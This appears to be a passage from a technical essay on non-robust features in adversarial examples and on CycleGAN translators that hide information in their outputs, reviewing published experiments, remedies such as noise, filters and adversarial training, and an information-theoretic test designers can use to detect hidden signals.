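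Crawford and colleagues then used the first of these networks to build another dataset. Its pictures looked like those built using an ordinary network, which suggests that the network was again relying on non-robust features. Training data can favour robust features without ensuring that a network learns them.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical case. Images of the two classes follow bell curves centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much images vary in each direction. The best classifier is

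$$\hat y = \text{sign}\,(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu)$$

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives a large weight to directions in which images vary little. Suppose one coordinate averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a fainter, independent one averages +0.1 or −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The faint coordinate alone identifies the class 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the strong one, and the classifier gives it 40 times the weight. But a change of 0.2 moves the faint coordinate from one class's average to the other's. Robust training acts as if the variances were larger and more equal, so the classifier relies less on the faint coordinate even though it is the better predictor.

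Tanay and Griffin had also attributed adversarial vulnerability to directions in which images vary little. Ilyas and colleagues interpret this explanation as overfitting, which better training might fix. In their own model, such a direction helps to classify new images, so a network trained only for accuracy tends to keep using it.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper, with replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations can fool a network without containing anything another network can learn from. The method uses the attacked network *f* and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same task from different random starting weights. It looks for a perturbed picture *x* that minimises

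$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[\,L(f_i, x, y)\,]$$

where *L* is the classification loss. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the target class *t*, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct class *y*. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-*t* experiment on CIFAR-10 with these perturbations.

| Perturbation | Attacked network answers *t* | Fresh network answers *t* | Accuracy after training on the altered pictures |
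|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, up to 8 steps per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Non-transferring, up to 8 steps per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, L2 norm up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Non-transferring, L2 norm up to 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% are below chance because the new networks learned to match the visible content to its wrong labels. Both L2 rows use a limit five times that of Ilyas and colleagues. At this limit, the typical change is 11.5 steps, which people may well notice.

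A perturbation can carry a digit to the attacked network, as in Ghamizi and colleagues' scheme, even if networks trained on it learn nothing from it. If the target digits were chosen at random, a success rate of 98.6% would convey at least 3.1 bits per picture. The two kinds of perturbation therefore differ in which networks can decode them, not in how many bits they can carry.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint patterns that predict the labels. Every image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier could tolerate changes of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fit even the wrong labels could be fooled by a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability here came from overfitting.

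Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who did the original work, accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They wrote that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing bugs will not be enough while useful non-robust features exist. They also counted Nakkiran's result as support, since the perturbations that did not transfer between models were the ones from which models learned nothing. This pattern fits their comparison of five architectures.

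Their formal definition is harder to defend. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all natural images and differs only on altered ones. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a related construction, which adds a useless but fragile quantity to a robust feature. The sum is still useful, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the fragile part.

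Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such mixtures, but reply that mixtures cannot explain the fixed-*t* result. If the features were mixtures, the attack would change only the useless part, the robust part would teach the new network the wrong label, and the network would fail on the test photographs. The experiment therefore supports a narrower idea of non-robust features than the formula expresses.

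### What else could have taught the network

Another comment, Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), points out that a small perturbation can also contain a faint version of a visible feature. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1. If the pictures are relabelled at random, the feature has no correlation with the new labels. Shifting each picture towards its new label raises the correlation to 0.1, which a network can learn from. With a fixed *t*, cats labelled "dog" still score about +0.9, so the feature still teaches a network to associate positive values with dogs, the reverse of the true relationship.

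To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. When trained on the random-*t* data, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The CIFAR-10 figure to compare this with is 63.3%; the 88% that Goh uses is the Restricted ImageNet result. When trained on the fixed-*t* data, the classifier reached 6.8%, so there was no sign of helpful leakage.

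The 23.5% is a minimum, since more complex robust features might leak more. Part of the 1.21 bits calculated above may therefore come from features people can see. The 0.55 bits from the fixed-*t* experiment are a safer estimate of what non-robust features provide.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) used no perturbations. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1% accuracy on test photographs, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test photographs. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A second network, trained only on those pictures and labels, classified real handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

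Wallace regards the original experiment as another case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its answers. In the clothing example, the perturbation is zero, but the labels still carry information about the first network. A good score after training on strange labels therefore does not by itself show that the pictures contained a hidden signal.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that distilling useful features is what they had in mind. If a network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, a new network trained on that label learns a real association. They add that imitation alone cannot explain Nakkiran's result. The labels on his perturbed pictures also matched the first network's predictions, yet a new network learned nothing useful from them, so something in the ordinary perturbations must matter.

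### Fragments of visible things, or shortcuts

The faint patterns may be small parts of things people recognise, even though they look like noise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give the texture of a dog's nose as an example. They trained networks on relabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and tested them on robustified photographs, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the non-robust features were unrelated to the robust ones, the networks should do no better than chance.

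The random-*t* network scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 test sets built from robust networks, and leakage could explain some of that. The fixed-*t* network scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, which leakage cannot explain, because its visible features pointed to the wrong class. This is good evidence that robust and non-robust features overlap somewhat, but not that they overlap much. By Fano's inequality, even 14.3% accuracy guarantees only about 0.01 bits of information about the label.

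Springer and colleagues also found that ordinary networks do not all use the same faint patterns. An ordinary network scored 58.3% on photographs rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, but 79.9% on photographs rebuilt from the features of a slightly robust one. Perturbations computed from slightly robust networks were also much better at making other networks predict a chosen class.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the patterns deserve to be called features at all. They argue that a real feature should help under many training objectives, not just when a network learns to predict labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of two datasets and trained networks on them in four ways:

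- predicting the label;
- contrastive learning, which matches different views of the same image;
- filling in masked parts of an image;
- removing noise, as diffusion models do.

They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the robust and non-robust ratios were 0.775 and 0.074 for contrastive learning, and 0.880 and 0.645 for predicting labels. Adversarial perturbations transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training objectives. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training.

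These results limit how widely useful the patterns are, but a low ratio does not mean that the images lack label information, because the ratio measures only what each kind of training keeps. The non-robust images came from a network trained on labels, so they preserve what such a network uses. Reproducing a very faint pattern barely reduces the error of a network trained to fill in missing parts of an image, so that network can discard the pattern before the linear classifier is applied.

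### Separating features from bugs

Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks rely on each mechanism. They retrained the attacked network four times from different random starting weights and averaged the four networks' predictions, written $\tilde f$. They then compared the predictions for the original picture *x* and the perturbed picture *x′*:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\bigl(\tilde f(x)\,\Vert\,\tilde f(x')\bigr)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

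*JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The denominator is the average distance between natural pictures of the original class and the target class. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' predictions as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means it worked only on the attacked network, a case Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

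The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that had a score below 0.10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which makes a network's performance less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

| Largest change per colour value | Ordinary network | With sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 steps | 39.6% | 16.2% |
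| 5 steps | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 steps | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Very faint attacks therefore work mostly through quirks of one network (bugs), while attacks at the common limit of 8 steps almost always use patterns that other networks also respond to. Sharpness-aware minimisation reduced the number of bugs, but the average change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at about 3.3 steps.

Bugs were also much easier to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to pictures with perturbations of up to 16 steps. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while pictures made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to their original label 85.7% of the time.

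When they repeated the relabelling experiment, new networks trained on images with ordinary perturbations reached 62.0% accuracy for random *t* and 33.4% for fixed *t*. Networks trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations reached 11.3% and 7.8%.

The score is based on the assumption that retrained networks learn much the same features. A faint pattern that predicts the label would still count as a bug if a network learned it in only some training runs. Springer and colleagues' results suggest that such patterns may be common. Crawford and colleagues themselves think that features and bugs probably form a continuum.

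The two sides now agree that both mechanisms exist and that ordinary attacks at common limits mainly exploit patterns that other networks share. The fixed-*t* experiment, which Crawford and colleagues reproduced at somewhat lower accuracy, is strong evidence that some of these patterns help to classify untouched photographs. It remains unclear how much of a normally trained network's accuracy depends on them, and nobody in this debate has defined non-robust features in a way that excludes the artificial cases.

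### Traces of cameras and software

Cameras and image processing also leave faint patterns in images, without any attacker. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied networks such as CLIP, which turn each image into a list of numbers that a program can use to find similar images. They found that similarity depends partly on the camera model and on processing such as JPEG compression, as well as on what the picture shows. The same query can therefore give different search results depending on how these traces are distributed among the images in the collection.

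Such a trace becomes a useful feature when it correlates with the label. If one camera took most of the cat photographs in a collection and another took most of the dog photographs, a network could often guess the animal from the camera's trace alone. In a collection with a different mix of cameras, the same trace could be useless or misleading.

### Race in filtered X-rays

It is harder to explain how networks can identify patients' race from medical images when radiologists cannot. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. The three largest datasets contained chest X-rays of 53,073, 65,400 and 90,518 patients.

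The researchers filtered the X-rays to find out which level of detail mattered for predicting race. TechTarget reports that performance generally stayed high when they removed coarse patterns, but became significantly worse when they removed a lot of fine detail. Olsen, a reporter for *MobiHealthNews*, writes that a network could still predict race from filtered images that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. So at least part of the signal must be in fine detail.

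The amount of label information is still small. Excluding patients of unknown race, the race label in the three chest X-ray datasets has an entropy of 0.95 to 1.20 bits per patient. Even a perfect prediction could not convey more than that, although an X-ray file stores millions of bits.

The study found that differences in disease rates and anatomy did not explain how the networks detected race, and neither did any single region of the body. According to TechTarget, the results also indicate that the networks were not relying on one hospital's way of taking images. In Emory University's (2022) report on the findings, Gichoya said that the team could not develop an easy solution because it did not know how the networks detected race. Gichoya was concerned that a diagnostic model might start to base medical decisions on race.

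The filtering tests show that this signal remains when the coarse patterns are gone. It would be non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense only if a small perturbation could also reverse its correlation with race, which the tests do not establish.

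## Reducing hidden information: noise, compression and changes to the training task

The simplest way to damage a hidden signal without knowing its code is to add random noise to the image. Shannon calculated how much information can survive. If the signal has a mean squared size *P* and the noise is Gaussian with variance *N*, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)\ \text{bits per value}$$

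Costa's dirty-paper result shows that a receiver who has never seen the cover image can do as well as one who has. The table applies the formula to the 196,608 values of a 256×256 colour image. Signal and noise are measured as root-mean-square changes.

| Hidden signal | Noise | *P*/*N* | Capacity of the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 3 steps | 0.444 | about 52,000 bits |
| 2 steps | 10 steps | 0.040 | about 5,600 bits |
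| 0.2 steps | 3 steps | 0.0044 | about 630 bits |

When the noise is much stronger than the signal, the capacity is close to 0.72 × *P*/*N* bits per value. Increasing the noise's standard deviation tenfold then cuts the capacity to a hundredth, but no amount of noise cuts it to zero. To bring a whole image's capacity for a two-step signal below one bit, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 750 steps, three times the range of colour values.

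Hidden information survives noise because the sender can repeat it. Suppose noise typically shifts each colour value by 10 steps and the sender wants to hide 1,000 bits. The sender assigns each bit 196 colour values of its own and a fixed pattern of +2 and −2, which is added for a 1 and subtracted for a 0. A receiver who can subtract the cover image then flips the sign of each remaining value where the pattern is negative, and adds up all 196. The signal contributes +392 for a 1 or −392 for a 0, while the noise typically contributes about 140 in either direction, so the receiver misreads only about one bit in 400.

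These capacities assume the best possible code, and a network may learn a much worse one. CycleGAN's reconstructions collapsed under noise of about three steps, but nothing in its training had rewarded a more robust code. Adding noise during training does reward one. HiDDeN distorts its images during training so that its messages will survive distortion. Most remedies for CycleGAN do nearly the same thing in the hope that the network will stop encoding messages, but it could learn a more robust code instead.

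### What rounding, compression and filters remove

Rounding every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 merges neighbouring values, so a faint pattern on a flat area of value 128 disappears. But rounding enlarges small differences near a boundary, where 135 becomes 128 and 137 becomes 144. A sender who knows the rule can also encode information in multiples of 16, if the limit on visible change allows steps that large.

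JPEG compression degrades fine patterns the most. A denoiser is a network that removes apparent noise, which is also mostly faint, fine variation. CycleGAN's original hidden code is most vulnerable to this kind of loss. Neither method removes coarse patterns, and neither can remove all hidden information without ruining the picture. Deleting the finest half of an image's patterns would still leave room for roughly 300,000 bits at 42 dB.

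A network can adapt to any of these operations if training can calculate how a change to the image affects the operation's output. Training then shifts the signal towards forms that survive the operation.

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, tested rounding on a system that labels street photographs. One network gives each pixel 20 scores, one per class, such as road or car, and a second network reconstructs the photograph from these scores. The researchers rounded the scores before the reconstruction and, to keep training possible, calculated the weight updates as if the rounding had changed nothing.

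They measured labelling with mean intersection over union. For each class, this metric divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number of pixels that the network or the true labels assign to that class. It then averages the results over all classes.

| Treatment of the scores | Labelling score | PSNR of the reconstructed photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 25.37 dB |
| Rounded to 16 levels | 43.3% | 25.54 dB |
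| Rounded to 4 levels | 45.1% | 25.30 dB |
| Rounded to 2 levels | 7.7% | 24.38 dB |
| Gaussian noise, best labelling result | 42.1% | 24.96 dB |
| Gaussian noise ten times as strong as the scores | 39.5% | 18.74 dB |

With four levels, the system began to recognise traffic signs, buses and trains, which it had missed before, and its reconstructions of the photographs hardly got worse. This suggests that rounding did not prevent the hidden signal, although Löhdefink and Fingscheidt interpret the improved recognition as a sign that it did. With two levels, the labelling collapsed but the system still reconstructed the photographs almost as well, so their detail cannot have depended on correct labels.

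Rounding improved the labelling but still left enough capacity for the whole photograph. At 512×256 pixels, 20 scores per pixel make 2.6 million numbers. Even when each score is rounded to one of four levels, or two bits, together they can hold 5.2 million bits, while the uncompressed photograph takes up 3.1 million.

### Training CycleGAN with noise

Bashkirova and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each generated map before *G* turned it back into a photograph, so that the cycle-consistency loss became

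$$\lVert G(F(x) + z) - x\rVert_1$$

where *z* is fresh noise at every training step. They chose the weakest noise that made details such as road texture, which a map should not contain, disappear from the reconstructions. For the aerial photographs and the game frames this was about 8 steps. Under such noise, a two-step signal in a 256×256 image still has a capacity of about 9,400 bits.

Their other remedy was a "guess" discriminator. Unlike the ordinary discriminator, it receives both a photograph and its reconstruction, in random order, and has to guess which is the reconstruction. The translators learn to make it guess wrong.

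On the pictures of two actors, adding noise during training reduced the noise-test score from 6.5 to 1.1, and the guess discriminator reduced it to 2.4. The mean squared error of the translations also fell, from 32.5 to 22.2 with noise and 23.6 with the discriminator. Results on the other datasets were less consistent. The palette test recolours each generated map with genuine map colours. Bashkirova and colleagues call its score "reconstruction honesty", although a lower score is better.

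| Training | Palette test, GTA | Palette test, aerial photographs | Noise test, GTA | Noise test, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CycleGAN | 27.4 ± 6.1 | 21.8 ± 5.2 | 447 | 251 |
| With noise | 9.2 ± 7.4 | 12.3 ± 4.4 | 94 | 222 |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 ± 7.0 | 7.5 ± 2.4 | 213 | 235 |

Both remedies clearly reduced the reliance on faint colour differences. But sensitivity to noise barely fell on aerial photographs, even in the version trained with noise. The visible translations improved only slightly. For example, accuracy on aerial photographs rose from 23.3% to about 24%.

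It is not obvious why the guess discriminator should work. It could not distinguish a perfect reconstruction from the original image, so it still rewards *F* for conveying every detail. When Bashkirova and colleagues used it, they also lowered the weights on the cycle-consistency loss from 10 to between 1 and 2, which alone would weaken the incentive to hide information. They kept the original weights when they tested the noise remedy on aerial photographs and actors, so those results are easier to interpret.

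With the guess discriminator, the system still reconstructed some road markings in the game frames from maps that did not show them. It also got around the remedy by mislabelling a green and white truck, unlike any in the training set. It labelled the green part as vegetation and the white part as building, and the reconstruction then looked roughly like the truck. Bashkirova and colleagues see this as an improvement because anyone can inspect the wrong labels. But the labels still roughly encoded the truck's colours, and the palette test would not detect this because every colour used is a genuine map colour.

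### Filters between the translators

Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, put a denoiser between the two translators. They wanted to turn daytime driving scenes into night scenes to train other networks, and hidden traces of the original make the pictures less suitable for this. Networks trained on their pictures did better than those trained on pictures from CycleGAN and two other translators.

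*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) compared this denoiser with Gaussian noise and a simple filter. The study's CycleGAN turned masks, in which ellipses mark the positions of cell nuclei, into artificial microscope images. In one extreme case, the generated image showed only one nucleus, yet the system recovered almost the whole mask from that image.

Unlike in the aerial photograph example, CycleGAN could solve this task without hiding information, because a microscope image can show every nucleus in the mask. This example is therefore better evidence than the one with the two actors that CycleGAN may hide information it could have shown. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator hardly reacts to missing nuclei, since an image with fewer of them still looks real.

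Their filter applies the discrete cosine transform, as JPEG does, but to the whole image at once, and sets the highest-frequency half of the coefficients to zero. They filtered only the copy that went into the cycle-consistency loss, and the discriminator received the unfiltered image. The denoiser was a network with fixed weights, already trained to remove Gaussian noise.

To measure the effect, they trained a nucleus-finding network on the generated images, using the recovered masks as labels, and tested it on real microscope images. If a mask contains nuclei that the image does not show, the network learns from wrong labels. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of nuclei found. The stricter test requires a closer match between detected and true outlines.

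| Method | F1 score | F1 score, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Original CycleGAN | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 |
| Cosine filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 |
| Denoiser | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 |

With the denoiser, some nuclei still appeared in the recovered mask but not in the image. With noise, the mask matched the image, but training became unstable, which explains the very large spread across only three runs. With the filter, Utz and colleagues no longer saw any hidden nuclei.

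The filter probably worked because, once the fine patterns were gone, drawing the nuclei was easier to learn than finding another code. It cannot have worked by leaving too little capacity. The busiest masks contain about 150 ellipses, and each takes roughly 30 bits to record its position, size, shape and angle. That makes about 4,500 bits per mask, and the remaining patterns could hold many times that. On a second, less varied set of microscope images, the original CycleGAN hid less information and the filter brought a smaller gain.

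Some kinds of damage hardly interfere with a hidden signal. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that add glasses or a smile to a photograph of a face. The edited face often lost its wrinkles and moles, but they returned when the network undid the edit. Flipping, rotating, scaling or recolouring the edited image during training did not stop this. That is unsurprising for a flip, which only rearranges the colour values. Adding random noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces still lacked fine detail.

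### Giving the missing detail its own channel

Another approach is to make hidden information unnecessary. Gao and colleagues split the signals inside their network into coarse and fine parts and passed the fine parts of the original photograph directly to the last stages of the network. An additional discriminator checked the fine detail of the result. The wrinkles then appeared in the edited face, so they no longer had to be hidden. This works for faces because, unlike in a street map, the detail belongs in the output.

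For maps, Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth image channel to red, green and blue to carry the information that the visible map leaves out. *Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) applies a version of this idea to translating photographs of shoes into line drawings and back. Because a line drawing does not show a shoe's colour, an additional network takes the photograph and the drawing and encodes the missing information as a separate list of numbers. The network that turns drawings into photographs receives both the drawing and the list.

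They compared it with a CycleGAN whose translators also received random numbers, meant to produce varied shoes from one drawing. Given a real drawing, this simpler system produced shoes in different colours as the random numbers changed. But when it had made the drawing itself from a photograph, it always produced the same shoe in the original colour. The drawing must have contained the colour, and the network ignored the random numbers.

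Augmented CycleGAN produced varied shoes in both cases, and noise in the drawings harmed its reconstructions less, so most of the missing detail had probably moved to the separate list. The network can still store detail in the drawing as well, and if the list is too short for all the missing detail, training still rewards hiding the rest there.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate channel to solve a different problem. Maps contain place names that aerial photographs do not show, so a translator that has learned to make convincing maps invents names. When CycleGAN translates a map into a photograph and back, it hides the real names in the photograph.

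StegoGAN splits the internal signals of the map-to-photograph translator into two groups. A small network scores each signal from 0 to 1 by how much it lacks a counterpart in photographs. Low-scoring signals go into the photograph, while high-scoring ones bypass it and go to the translator that restores the map. Faint noise added to the photograph discourages hiding the high-scoring signals there. When the system later translates a real photograph into a map, nothing comes through the bypass, so the map has no invented names.

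On French maps, the share of pixels within two steps of the correct colour rose from 15.1% with CycleGAN to 66.1% with StegoGAN. In a test with brain scans of healthy people, CycleGAN's translations contained false tumours at a rate of 22.7%, against 4.2% for StegoGAN. These figures measure invented content, not hidden information. Because the noise has a strength of at most 2.6 steps, a sturdier code could survive in the photographs. Wu and colleagues did not look for one.

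If everything can go through a bypass, the translators can meet the training objective without learning to translate. StegoGAN therefore penalises high scores to limit how much passes through. Without that penalty, a measure of the difference between generated and real maps rose from 77 to 271.

The designer can also put a smaller weight on reconstructing the richer kind of image, such as the aerial photograph, as Bashkirova and colleagues recommend. Removing that part of the loss altogether would remove its reward for hiding roof colours in the map, but the round trip from photograph to map and back also helps to tie each map to its photograph. In their test on game frames, smaller weights alone made the translations unreliable. A smaller weight on the richer images would not have helped with the nuclei, because there the network used the hidden signal to reconstruct the simpler masks.

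### Adversarial training as a filter

Noise, filters and bypasses change the image or the task. Adversarial training changes the network that receives the image. It adjusts the network's weights θ to perform well under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

At each training step, the algorithm searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the classification loss *L*, usually by projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A feature that the attacker can reverse within the limit ε misleads the network during training, so the network learns to ignore it. The faint pattern stays in the image, so another network can still detect it.

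Patterns aligned with a network's weights affect it far more strongly than random noise does, so they are a much more demanding test. CycleGAN's *F* learns to produce such patterns, so a translator trained to tolerate random noise may still respond to them. Bashkirova and colleagues used random noise because nobody can separate the hidden signal from the map and train against it directly.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes an explanation for why networks drop non-robust features under this training. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Features that an attacker can flip add to the loss and interfere more with others that share the same neurons, so dropping them reduces both the loss and the interference. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that fits its experiments.

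Adversarial training lowers accuracy because non-robust features are often useful. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 published adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024. The last column compares their accuracy on unaltered images with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Images and attack limit | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Difference from ordinary training |
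|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the difference shrinks to 14.0 points if only exact matches in design count. Discarded features may not explain all of the loss, since attacked images may also be harder for networks to fit. The filter is also incomplete, because attackers could still turn about a third of all answers from right to wrong on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 steps.

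Testing a network with a weak attack makes it seem less sensitive to faint patterns than it is. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet model's accuracy on the same 1,000 images was 55.1% under projected gradient descent but 50.1% under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured a drawback and a benefit of adversarial training. They trained ordinary and adversarially trained networks on small medical images, then tested them on clean images and on copies with blur, noise, compression and other corruptions. The percentages are averages over the classes, so common diagnoses do not dominate them.

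| Images and training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue samples, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets. It raised accuracy on corrupted images in every dataset except a set of chest X-rays used to detect pneumonia. This suggests that the faint patterns ordinary networks rely on are fragile under both everyday damage and attack. Mouton and colleagues did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy.

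They also repeated the relabelling experiment with random target classes. A network trained only on perturbed tissue samples with random labels classified 59.2% of unperturbed samples correctly, compared with 11% by chance. Faint versions of visible features may explain part of this result, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The researchers did not run the version with fixed target classes, which would rule out that explanation.

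Newer methods try to reduce the accuracy lost through adversarial training. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) restricts the attacks during training so that they leave the important parts of the picture alone. The network can then keep useful non-robust features of the object while it learns to ignore those of the background. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher accuracy both with and without attacks than earlier adversarial training methods. Its comparisons are with other adversarially trained networks, so they don't establish that the loss has been eliminated.

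### A test for designers

Before training a system like CycleGAN, a designer can estimate whether its loss will reward hidden information by comparing how much information an output can visibly hold with how much the loss requires it to carry. For maps, the designer can estimate the first amount by reducing genuine maps to their few standard colours and compressing them losslessly. The average file size is an upper estimate. The designer can roughly estimate the second amount by compressing the photographs until they are about as inaccurate as the reconstructions should be. This estimate is probably too high, because a better compressor would need fewer bits.

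Counting one kind of detail is often easier. Suppose a photograph shows 200 roofs, each equally likely to be dark, medium or light, and the map draws them all in the same grey. A perfect reconstruction needs 200 × log₂ 3 ≈ 317 bits that the visible map does not contain. If the trained system gets 95% of the shades right, Fano's inequality implies that the map carries at least 1.25 bits per roof, or about 250 bits in total. Unless something else in the map reveals the shades, that information must be hidden.

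A large gap between the two numbers suggests hidden information, but a small gap doesn't rule it out, because CycleGAN also hid nuclei that it could have drawn. The designer therefore has to disturb the trained system's output while keeping its visible content the same, and see whether performance falls. Noise of several strengths, rounding to the standard colours, JPEG compression and blur each remove different signals, so it makes sense to try them all. Carefully redrawing the map by hand, or with a program that copies only the visible shapes, removes more than any of them.

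Disturbing the input can reduce a network's performance even if the network isn't using hidden information, as UNIT's results suggest, so the test needs a control. The designer can disturb genuine maps in the same way and check whether the photographs made from them degrade as much. The experiment with shoes suggests a comparison without noise, in which the designer gives the second network real and generated drawings and checks whether it treats them differently.

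Gao and colleagues also tested their face editor by asking it to change nothing, then feeding the output back with the same request. The first output had lost hair detail and wrinkles, but these reappeared in the second. Since both outputs should have matched the original photograph, the researchers could see exactly which details were hidden in the first output.

If performance does not fall, the output may still contain a code that survives the disturbance. For example, a flip would not have exposed the hidden wrinkles, nor would rounding to the standard colours have exposed the truck's paint. The result also applies only to the network that read the output, since another network might recover information that this one ignores. Even with noise of 10 steps, a two-step signal can still carry up to about 5,600 bits, more than enough for the shades of 200 roofs.
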